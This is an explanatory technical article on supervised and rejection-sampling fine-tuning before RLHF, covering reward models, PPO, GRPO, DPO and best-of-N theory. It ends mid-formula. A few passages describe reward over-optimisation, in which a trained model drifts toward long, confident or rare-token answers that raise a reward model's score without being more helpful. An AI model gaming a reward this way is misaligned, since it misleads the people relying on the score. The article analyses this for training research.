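# Supervised and Rejection-Sampling Fine-Tuning Before Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

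## The basics: example answers, preference rewards and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and rejection-sampling fine-tuning are stages in training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. SFT trains a model on example answers, and rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains it on the best of its own answers. Both usually come before reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or between rounds of it. In RLHF, developers adjust the model so that its answers score better by people's judgements. OpenAI used SFT before reinforcement learning when it made InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes that sequence as the canonical one from which later recipes developed.

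### From a base model to example answers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, software samples a token from those probabilities, appends it and repeats. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. This training does not ensure that the most likely text after a request is an answer.

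OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives an example in which the prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing, in a few sentences, for a six-year-old. GPT-3, a base model, continued with four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. That is a reasonable guess at how a web page might continue, since the prompt could easily appear in a list of exercises. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further, began its completion with "People went to the moon".

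The base model already has most of the knowledge it needs here. Lambert prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The continuation names George W. Bush at once, then goes off topic with fragments of legislation and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a version trained further by the Allen Institute for AI, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

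SFT is the first step from one kind of behaviour to the other. Someone writes a good answer to the moon prompt, and training raises the probability that the model gives to that answer, token by token. The quantity that training lowers, called the loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the example answer, which is $T$ tokens long. The token at position $t$ is $y_t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. The model $\pi_\theta$ gives a probability to each possible next token, and $\theta$ is its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it probability 0.5, 3.0 if the probability is 0.05, and nothing if the probability is 1.

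Fine-tuning on example answers uses the same loss as training on web text, but Lambert lists differences in the data and settings. Each example is a prompt and a reply, separated by markers. The loss skips the prompt's tokens, so the model trains only on producing replies. The adjustments to the model are also typically ten to a hundred times smaller.

This loss treats the example as the only right answer. It gives no credit for a different but equally good explanation of the moon landing, and no example shows the model what a bad answer looks like. In training, the model also always continues from the example's words, whereas in use it continues from its own. One odd token leads to text unlike anything in the examples, which makes the next token more likely to be odd too. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the two methods,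 points to the same weakness in behaviour cloning, the older practice of training an agent to copy an expert's actions.

### Comparisons and the reward model

After SFT the model answers the moon prompt, but some answers are better than others, so the developer samples several and asks a labeller to rank them. If one answer describes a big rocket and a long trip, and another describes two spacecraft docking in lunar orbit, the labeller would probably rank the rocket answer higher for a six-year-old. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labellers rank four to nine answers at a time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.

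The pairs train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from the SFT model by replacing the last layer. For each pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula rests on an assumption known as the Bradley-Terry model: the probability that a labeller prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the reward model puts the probability of the labeller's choice at 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. With equal scores the loss is 0.69. With the chosen answer 2 points lower, it is 2.13.

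The reward model's loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it, and a score on its own has no meaning. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero. They also report that most of their comparisons were between answers from SFT models. The SFT stage therefore affects the reward as well as the model, because the reward model trains mainly on the kind of answer that the SFT model tends to produce.

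### Reinforcement learning and the reference model

Reinforcement learning now adjusts the SFT model so that its answers score higher. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, first over prompts $x$ and then over answers $y$. The subscript $y \sim \pi_\theta$ means that the answers come from the model in training, which makes the method on-policy. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the SFT model. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y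 \mid x)$ over the trained model's answers, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for a given divergence. If the trained model gives an answer eight times the probability that the reference model does, the difference in logarithms is 2.08, so a $\beta$ of 0.1 subtracts about 0.21 points from that answer's reward.

The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the labellers' judgements. Lambert describes how, with enough optimisation, a model may drift towards long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, or repeat rare tokens that happen to raise the score. This is called over-optimisation. Keeping the model close to the reference model keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

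SFT is mathematically close to reinforcement learning. A basic reinforcement learning update raises the log-probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. Jiang and colleagues set out a result in which SFT is the same update with an unusual reward, which is zero for every sampled answer except an exact copy of the example. The reward for an exact copy is one divided by the probability that the model gave it, so an example with a probability of one in a hundred would carry a reward of 100. Seen this way, SFT pulls the model most strongly towards the examples it was least likely to produce.

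### Algorithms that use the scores or the pairs

The objective does not specify how to change the parameters. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, begins each round by sampling answers and scoring them with the reward model. Another network, the value model, predicts the final score from each point in the answer. A token's advantage is the outcome minus that prediction. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Several updates on one batch could change the model a lot based on little evidence, so PPO compares each token's new probability with its probability when the batch was sampled, and stops encouraging changes beyond a set limit. With a limit of 0.2, PPO stops pushing up the probability of a token with a positive advantage once it has risen by more than a fifth.

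The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which keeps the limit but drops the value model to save memory. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which applies to every token in that answer. Four moon answers with scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3 get advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

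Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a reward model nor fresh samples. It starts from the fact that the penalised objective above has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Turned round, this expresses the reward through the probabilities of the two models, plus a term that cancels when both answers belong to the same prompt. Putting that expression into the reward-model loss gives

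$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

The DPO loss falls whenever the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. Lambert suggests this as one possible reason why DPO does slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons. Another possible reason is that the pairs often come from older or different models, so the training is not on-policy.

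On-policy distillation replaces the score with feedback from a teacher, a second model that is stronger or more specialised. The student generates an answer, and the teacher computes the probability of each token given the text before it. If the student gave a token probability 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the signal is $\log 0.1 - \log 0.4$, about −1.4, and training makes the token less likely. In SFT on a teacher's answers, the student only learns to continue the teacher's text, whereas on-policy distillation corrects it where its own answers go wrong. The teacher also provides a signal for every token, while a reward model gives a single number for the whole answer.

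Rejection-sampling fine-tuning lies between imitation and reinforcement learning. The developer samples several answers per prompt from the model, keeps those that score best or pass a filter, and runs ordinary SFT on them. Best-of-N sampling also samples N answers and selects the best, but it returns that answer instead of training the model on it.

### Preference rewards and verifiable rewards

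No program can mark an explanation of the moon landing right or wrong, so the sequence above needs labellers and a reward model. They produce a preference reward, which can also be based on an AI model's judgements instead of people's. Other tasks can be checked automatically. If a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, the correct answer is 77, and a short script can extract the final number from the response and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Computer code is usually checked with a set of tests that it must pass. Rewards from automatic checks like these are called verifiable rewards. The same algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, work with both kinds of reward.

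Much of the 2025 and 2026 evidence on how SFT and reinforcement learning interact comes from mathematics and code, and it may not carry over to preference training. Preference rewards are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of the labellers whose data they were trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 70%. Training against such a reward also eventually stops producing real improvement. Lambert describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a language model against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer showed up on the other. Checking a final answer does not become less reliable in this way as training continues,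 although tests can miss a bug. The benefits of long training in mathematics are therefore weak evidence that it would also help when the reward comes from a reward model.

Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have removed the KL penalty because verifiable rewards are harder to over-optimise. Without the penalty, the objective no longer keeps the final model close to the SFT model. The SFT stage can then affect the final model only through where RL training starts and what the model samples from there.

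The starting model's skill probably matters more when rewards are zero or one. If every sampled solution to a hard problem fails, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, whereas a reward model will nearly always score one poor essay above another. In preference training, changing the SFT stage may also change the reward model, because the SFT model supplies its initial parameters and many of the answers in its training pairs. The SFT stage has no such effect on a script that checks for the answer 77. These arguments rest on how the methods work and don't show how large each effect is.

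### Entropy and pass@k

Two measurements recur in this research, and both concern variety. Entropy describes how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v) \log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ and the sum runs over all tokens. If four tokens have probability 0.25 each, the entropy is 1.39. If one has 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, it is 0.17. Low entropy is no fault where only one continuation makes sense. But reinforcement learning improves a model by comparing different answers, and a model that produces nearly the same answer every time offers little to compare. Jiang and colleagues describe a line of work on preventing "entropy collapse", in which training drives the entropy down too far.

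Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, it equals $1 - (1-p)^k$. Suppose model A has a 20% chance of solving each of ten mathematics problems on any attempt, while model B always solves four of them and never solves the other six. Averaged over the ten problems, pass@1 is 20% for A and 40% for B, but pass@10 is 89% for A and still 40% for B. Training that turned A into B would double the success rate for a user who sees one answer, but it would also remove the occasional successes on six problems that further reinforcement learning could have built on. Pass@k needs a definition of "correct", so it suits verifiable tasks. For open-ended requests like the moon prompt, researchers have to measure variety in other ways.

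A developer who trains a model through this sequence has to decide how much to invest in the early stages. That depends on what supervised and rejection-sampling fine-tuning do to a model that reinforcement learning alone would not, which order or mixture of stages works best, and how much of what the model learns in the early stages remains in the final model.

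## What rejection-sampling fine-tuning does to a model, in theory

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses the same loss as SFT on human-written examples, but the examples come from the model itself, so we can calculate how training changes the model's answers. The calculation assumes that the fine-tuned model reproduces the distribution of selected answers exactly, which no real training run achieves. It still shows in which direction the method moves a model and how far it can move it.

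### The procedure and the choice of what to keep

The developer first chooses prompts. Reusing those from the SFT stage is simplest, though Lambert warns that it can cause some overfitting. The current model then writes N answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that the answers differ. The developer scores the answers, selects some, and trains on them with ordinary SFT. The new model can then write the answers for another round. Lambert traces the name to statistics, where rejection sampling means drawing from a convenient distribution and discarding the draws that fail a test. Meta used the method for its Llama 2 chat models and many other developers have used it since, but Lambert finds little published detail on how they set it up.

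One setting that matters is the rule for keeping answers. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each:

| Prompt | Scores of the four answers | Kept: best per prompt | Kept: top five overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

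Keeping the top five overall replaces a mediocre answer to prompt 5 with a second good answer to prompt 3. With a preference reward, this relies on comparing scores across prompts, which the reward model wasn't trained to do. Its loss depends only on score differences within a prompt, so adding 0.3 to the scores of all four answers to prompt 5 would leave the loss unchanged. But prompt 5 would then supply two of the top five answers and prompt 1 none. A verifiable reward doesn't have this problem, because a score of 1 means "correct" for every prompt. The developer can then keep every correct answer, but the dataset will be full of easy prompts.

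All of the method's effect comes from selecting which answers to train on. If a model trains on its own unfiltered answers, the updates cancel out on average, because the answers already occur with the probabilities the model assigns them. Lambert's companion code therefore pairs each run with a control that keeps answers at random. If the reward-selected run does no better than its control, the scores or the samples carried no useful signal.

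### Best-of-4 on three answers

Suppose a model can give only three answers when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. Answer A is full of engineering terms and has probability 0.7. Answer B is plainer and has probability 0.2. Answer C, about the big rocket and the long trip, has probability 0.1. The reward model scores them 1, 2 and 3, respectively. The developer samples four answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

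A survives only if all four draws are A, which happens with probability $0.7^4 = 0.240$. The best draw is A or B whenever none of the four is C, and that has probability $0.9^4 = 0.656$. Subtracting 0.240 leaves 0.416 for B, and the remaining 0.344 goes to C. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general formula:

$$\pi_N(y \mid x) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

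Here $F(y)$ is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The formula assumes that no two different answers have the same score.

Fine-tuning that fits this distribution perfectly changes the probabilities of the three answers from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to about 0.24, 0.42 and 0.34. One draw from the new model is as good as the best of four draws from the old one. But if a better answer, D, has zero probability under the old model, it never appears in the draws, and its probability is still zero after training, whatever N is.

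The new model's KL divergence from the old one is 0.47. Beirami and colleagues proved that $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which many papers have used as the KL divergence for best-of-N, is only an upper bound. Here it gives 0.64. They also proved that the win rate, the chance that an answer from the new model scores higher than one from the old model, with a tie counted as half, is at most $N/(N+1)$. If we draw N+1 answers from the old model and give N to the best-of-N side and one to its opponent, each answer is equally likely to be the highest, so the best-of-N side wins N times out of N+1 if there are no ties.

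| N | KL divergence, at most | Win rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |

The true values come close to these bounds when every answer is so unlikely that the same one is rarely sampled twice, as with long open-ended replies. In the three-answer example, repeats are common and the win rate is 74% instead of 80%. Beirami and colleagues found that the KL formula gives clearly too high a value for prompts like "What is the capital of France?", even when N is about 20. In their example of a model with two equally likely answers, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0, the KL divergence never exceeds 0.69 and the win rate never exceeds 75%, however large N becomes. Verifiable rewards often produce ties, so the table mostly describes preference rewards. These win rates are also based on the reward model's own scores, so a win rate of 80%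 does not mean that people would choose the new answer 80% of the time.

### Repeating the round

A second round of best-of-4 samples from the new probabilities, so the best of four draws is A with probability $0.240^4 = 0.003$, B with probability 0.18 and C with probability 0.81. A single round of best-of-16 on the original model gives exactly the same probabilities, because $(0.7^4)^4 = 0.7^{16}$. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact in a training method that repeats best-of-N many times, with N as small as 2. Two rounds of best-of-4 take eight samples per prompt, while one round of best-of-16 takes 16. Three rounds of best-of-4 take 12 and match best-of-64.

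This saving requires a separate training run for every round, and the equality holds only if each run fits perfectly, which is a strong assumption. If the developer keeps one answer per prompt, the moon prompt contributes a single example, perhaps answer B, and a model that memorised it would give B every time. The model can learn proportions like 0.24, 0.42 and 0.34 only from many similar prompts taken together. Errors in the first round's fit also carry over into the second. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes the repeated sampling as a major bottleneck even when N is small, and proposes an approximation that needs less computation.

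The result also depends on the direction of the KL divergence being minimised. SFT on selected answers minimises the divergence from the best-of-N distribution to the model, so the loss is large wherever the model gives a selected answer a low probability. A model that cannot match the distribution exactly will spread its probability over all the answers in the data, including the mediocre ones. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) minimise the divergence in the opposite direction, which favours concentrating on answers that are likely under best-of-N. Sessa and colleagues use a weighted mixture of the two. In their summarisation test with N = 8 and a learned reward model, the SFT direction alone raised the reward less than either the opposite direction or the mixture.

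### Comparison with the optimum of the penalised objective

RLHF aims at a different distribution, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, which weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. Take the rewards 1, 2 and 3 and choose $\beta$ so that the average reward equals that of best-of-4, which is 2.10. The required value is about 0.90, and the solution compares with best-of-4 as follows:

| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence |
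|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 0 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 2.10 | 0.47 |
| Penalised optimum | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 2.10 | 0.42 |

The optimum reaches the same average reward as best-of-4 with slightly less drift, but its probabilities are quite different. Best-of-4 lowers the probability of the worst answer more than the optimum does, and raises the probability of the best answer less. In their own three-answer example, Beirami and colleagues also found that the two methods gave visibly different distributions but nearly the same win rate for a given KL divergence. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the two distributions become the same in the limit of long answers, under simplifying assumptions about the model. The proof requires the number of samples to grow exponentially with the length of the answer, so it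 only weakly supports treating the distributions as equal at N = 4.

Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-N is the exact solution of a penalised objective, but with a different reward. Apart from a small correction for repeated answers, the reward is the logarithm of the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given answer. The penalty coefficient is $\beta = 1/(N-1)$, so a larger N means a weaker penalty, with $\beta$ falling from 0.33 at N = 4 to 0.016 at N = 64.

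Because of the logarithm, avoiding bad answers counts for more than finding excellent ones. Moving from the 10th percentile to the median raises it by 1.6, while moving from the median to the top raises it by only 0.7. The size of the original scores has no effect. If the reward model gave C a score of 300 instead of 3, best-of-4 would select the same data, whereas the penalised optimum at $\beta = 0.90$ would put nearly all its probability on C. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes best-of-N harder to over-optimise than standard RLHF. It should help when scores are far too high, but not when the reward model ranks answers in the wrong order.

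### Why the first step matches the policy gradient

With a reward of 0 or 1, rejection-sampling fine-tuning on all accepted answers begins as reinforcement learning. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, the direction in which to change the parameters so that the log-probability of answer $y_i$ rises fastest. The basic policy gradient, known as REINFORCE, averages reward times $g_i$ over all N draws. SFT averages $g_i$ over the K answers that passed:

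$$\text{REINFORCE: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, g_i \qquad\qquad \text{SFT on accepted answers: } \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, g_i$$

The sums are identical, because a wrong answer has $r_i = 0$ and drops out of both. Suppose the model samples ten answers to each of two problems and gets eight right on the easy one and one on the hard one. REINFORCE adds up nine gradients and divides by 20, while SFT on the pooled correct answers divides the same sum by nine. The SFT step is 2.2 times as long and points in the same direction, so a smaller learning rate would make the two equal.

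With a preference reward, the first SFT step on best-of-N answers is a policy gradient step in which each answer's reward is the factor by which selection multiplied its probability. This factor is 0.34 for A, 2.08 for B and 3.44 for C. So the reward model's original scores of 1, 2 and 3 affect the step only through their order.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a derivation, following Qin and Springenberg, that also shows why the match does not last. Let $u$ be the current probability of a correct answer divided by its probability when the developer drew the samples. The model's success rate is the average of $u$ over the old draws, with incorrect draws counted as zero. For any positive number, $u \geq 1 + \log u$. Replacing $u$ with $1 + \log u$ gives the SFT objective plus a constant, so SFT on filtered answers raises a lower bound on the success rate. At the start, $u =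 1$, and the two expressions have the same value and slope. When a correct answer becomes five times as likely, $u$ is 5 and the bound is 2.6. When it becomes ten times less likely, $u$ is 0.1 and the bound is $-1.3$. The SFT objective therefore rises less than the reinforcement learning objective when a correct answer becomes much more likely, and falls much further when one becomes much less likely.

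### Where the methods part

After the first training step, the samples no longer reflect the current model. If an answer had probability 0.1 when the developer drew the data and has 0.3 now, fresh sampling would produce it three times as often, but SFT keeps using the old proportions. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, with a PPO-style limit on the ratio. Plain SFT trains the model to match a fixed target, the old model's filtered answers. Once the model matches it, it learns nothing more until someone draws new samples.

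Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also differs from most reinforcement learning in how it treats wrong answers. Basic REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 ignores them too, but most reinforcement learning in practice subtracts the average reward first, which gives them a negative weight. If two of ten answers are correct, GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of 2 and each wrong answer −0.5. On fresh samples, subtracting the average makes the gradient less noisy without changing its expected direction. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning skips this step and discards the eight wrong answers, although the developer has paid to generate them.

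Discarding wrong answers makes sense when the samples are stale. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out that training can lower the log-probability of a wrong answer without limit. With fresh samples the problem corrects itself, because an answer that has become unlikely stops appearing. In a fixed dataset the same wrong answer returns in every pass, and the repeated updates can eventually wreck the model. Training only on accepted answers is stable, but Le Roux and colleagues argue that it keeps the model closer to the distribution that produced the data and allows less progress before new samples are needed.

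The weighting of prompts also changes if the developer keeps one correct answer per prompt instead of all of them. In the example with two problems, the easy one then supplies one training example instead of eight, and the hard one still supplies one. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show what this does to the objective. REINFORCE raises the average of $p$, the probability of a correct answer. Rejection sampling with equal weight per prompt raises approximately the average of $\log p$, whose slope is $1/p$, so hard prompts count for more. With N draws, the weight relative to REINFORCE is

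$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}$$

which never exceeds N. At N = 10, a problem that the model solves 80% of the time has weight 1.25 and one that it solves 10% of the time has weight 6.5. GRPO also favours the harder of these two problems, but only by a factor of about 1.3, if one uses the idealised version that Davis and Recht analyse.

Researchers disagree about whether $\log p$ is the better objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as the principled choice, by analogy with supervised learning, and describes the usual reinforcement learning objective as a first approximation to it. In its expansion, the gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of pass@1, plus half that of pass@2, plus a third that of pass@3, and so on. Training on one correct answer out of N draws follows this expansion through the pass@N term. Davis and Recht see no rigorous case for the logarithm when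 a question has many correct answers. They note that a model that is always right maximizes all these objectives, and they expect the most useful weighting to vary with the task. Both papers concern verifiable rewards. The choice of objective matters most when a model can't solve every problem, because it determines which problems get the limited training.

### What to expect over several rounds

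The first round should bring the largest gain. One round of best-of-4 can raise the win rate against the starting model from 50% to 80%, while the next two rounds together add at most 18.5 points. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites experiments in which reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, for both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. By that rule, going from best-of-4 to best-of-64 makes the KL bound five times as large but the reward gain only 2.2 times as large.

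The second round need not help less than the first, however. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) study a softer kind of selection, in which a person picks one of K samples with probabilities that depend on their rewards. They prove that each round's improvement is at least proportional to the variance of the reward, suitably rescaled. In the moon example, the gains also rise and fall with the variance. Over three rounds of best-of-4, the average reward goes from 1.40 to 2.10, 2.81 and 3.00. The gains are 0.70, 0.71 and 0.19, and the variances before each round are 0.44, 0.57 and 0.16. A model whose good answers are rare may make most of its improvement after the first round, while a model that already answers consistently has little to gain from selection.

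Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is limited by what the model can already produce. Even when an answer's probability is above zero, a round of best-of-N can multiply it by at most N. An answer that appears once in 10,000 draws therefore needs at least seven rounds of best-of-4 to make up most of the model's answers. For any single prompt, it would almost certainly never enter the data, since four draws have a 0.04% chance of containing it. These limits apply to each prompt separately. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so training on problems it can solve may make it better at some that it can't, and the theory doesn't account for this.

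Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, find a similar limit when a model scores its own answers by the probability it assigns them, without a preference reward or a verifiable one. They prove that SFT on the best of N answers works about as well as any method in the worst case, if the model already gives enough probability to good answers. This training adds no information to the model and only makes it more likely to give good answers it could already produce. They also prove that reinforcement learning can avoid the requirement by deliberately exploring unusual answers. Standard RLHF does not explore in this way, and Davis and Recht stress that no policy-gradient method can learn from correct answers that neither the model nor the engineer can generate.

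Repeated selection should also reduce variety, though not always immediately. For the three moon answers, entropy goes from 0.80 in the starting model to 1.07, 0.50 and 0.01 over three rounds. It rises at first because the worst answer dominated the starting model. After three rounds the model gives C 99.9% of the time. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the process ends in the starting model's distribution restricted to the answers with the highest reward. That may be a single answer for a preference reward, but for a verifiable reward it is every correct answer the model could already give, in the original proportions. Two valid methods that start at 3 to 1 should therefore stay at 3 to 1. In practice small samples will disturb that balance, and a method missing from one round's data may become rarer in the next.

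Mixing in other data prevents the collapse. Suppose half of each round's examples are unselected samples from the starting model and half are best-of-4 samples from the current one. The moon answers settle at about 0.36, 0.12 and 0.52, with an average reward of 2.17. Ferbach and colleagues prove for their kind of selection that such a mixture keeps the model within a bounded KL divergence of the reference distribution while still raising the reward above its starting level. Yang and colleagues find a comparable result for repeated best-of-N, which drives the model to the top-scoring answers unless suitable mixing keeps it at a compromise with the reference model. The developer gives up some reward by mixing, as with the KL penalty in reinforcement learning.

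Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also reinforces the reward's mistakes. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers to some prompt are bad but get the highest score of all. Best-of-4 selects one of them 3.9% of the time, best-of-16 15% of the time and best-of-64 47% of the time. Three well-fitted rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to best-of-64, so they would raise the share of bad answers to that prompt from 1% to 47%. A verifiable reward can also accept bad answers, for instance when a solution reaches the right number through faulty steps, but a pass-or-fail check cannot rank them above sound ones.

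Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that with an imperfect reward model the true quality of best-of-N answers can fall once N passes a certain size. When they used a learned reward model to choose answers to grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the reward model's scores kept rising. They also prove that no selection method can fully avoid the loss caused by reward errors, which do more damage when the starting model is weak. If the reward model is typically off by 0.1, then in the worst case the unavoidable loss is at least 0.1 when the starting model gives the good answer once in 16 draws, and at least 0.2 when it does so once in 64. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-N is close to optimal when the aim is a high win rate, even though it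 falls short for average reward.

A more cautious reward model can recover some of the loss. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, retrained a preference reward model to give lower scores to the answers that best-of-N selected, while still fitting the human comparisons. On a summarisation task, the selected summaries then beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0% with the original reward model. Those win rates are for best-of-N selection without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the original reward model's selections would teach the language model to write the overrated summaries, and the next round would start from that fine-tuned model.

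## Why reinforcement learning depends on its starting model, in theory

Reinforcement learning shares the main limit of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, because it can only reward answers that the model already produces. This is one reason to use SFT first. The others are that the scorer must be able to read the model's output, that a reward model is accurate only on answers like those in its training data, and that the starting model usually also serves as the reference model. The argument against using SFT first is that it narrows the range of answers a model produces, and so can remove some that reinforcement learning would have rewarded.

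### Some answers must earn a reward

When GRPO uses a verifiable reward of 0 or 1 and samples eight answers per prompt, the model learns nothing from a group whose answers are all wrong or all right. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, such a group occurs with probability $(1-p)^8 + p^8$.

| Success rate | Groups with no contrast |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% |
| 1% | 92.3% |
| 5% | 66.3% |
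| 20% | 16.8% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 92.3% |

With groups of eight and a success rate of 1%, a developer generates about 104 answers for every group that contains both successes and failures. At 20%, the figure is about 10. Larger groups don't change this much. At a 1% success rate, a group of 64 contains both 47% of the time, but eight groups of eight use the same number of answers and are just as likely to include at least one such group. When only one of eight answers succeeds, it gets an advantage of 2.6 and each failure gets −0.4, so a low success rate makes useful groups rare but doesn't make the learning signal from each one weak.

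Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested what happens when the starting model's success rate is near zero. Three small language models learned two operations on five-digit strings: rotating the string, and adding three to its first digit. All three could do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 held-out problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts per problem. After 150 GRPO updates with a verifiable reward, two models still solved none, while the third reached 48%. Before GRPO, the third model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts, and those rare successes were apparently enough for it to learn from. Supervised fine-tuning on 100 examples of combined problems raised the success rate of one of the other two models to 6%, and GRPO then raised it to 45%.

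### When a graded reward gives little signal

Preference training rarely produces groups of answers with identical rewards, but it can still stall. The exact gradient of the average reward weights each answer by its probability times the gap between its reward and the average. Suppose 99.9% of a model's answers score 0 and the other 0.1% score 1. The common answers contribute little to the gradient because their reward is almost exactly average, and the good answer contributes little because its probability is only 0.001. SFT on the good answer doesn't multiply the gradient by that probability, and its loss of 6.9 produces a strong gradient.

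Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, turned this into a theorem:

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma\;\mathrm{std}(r)^{2/3}$$

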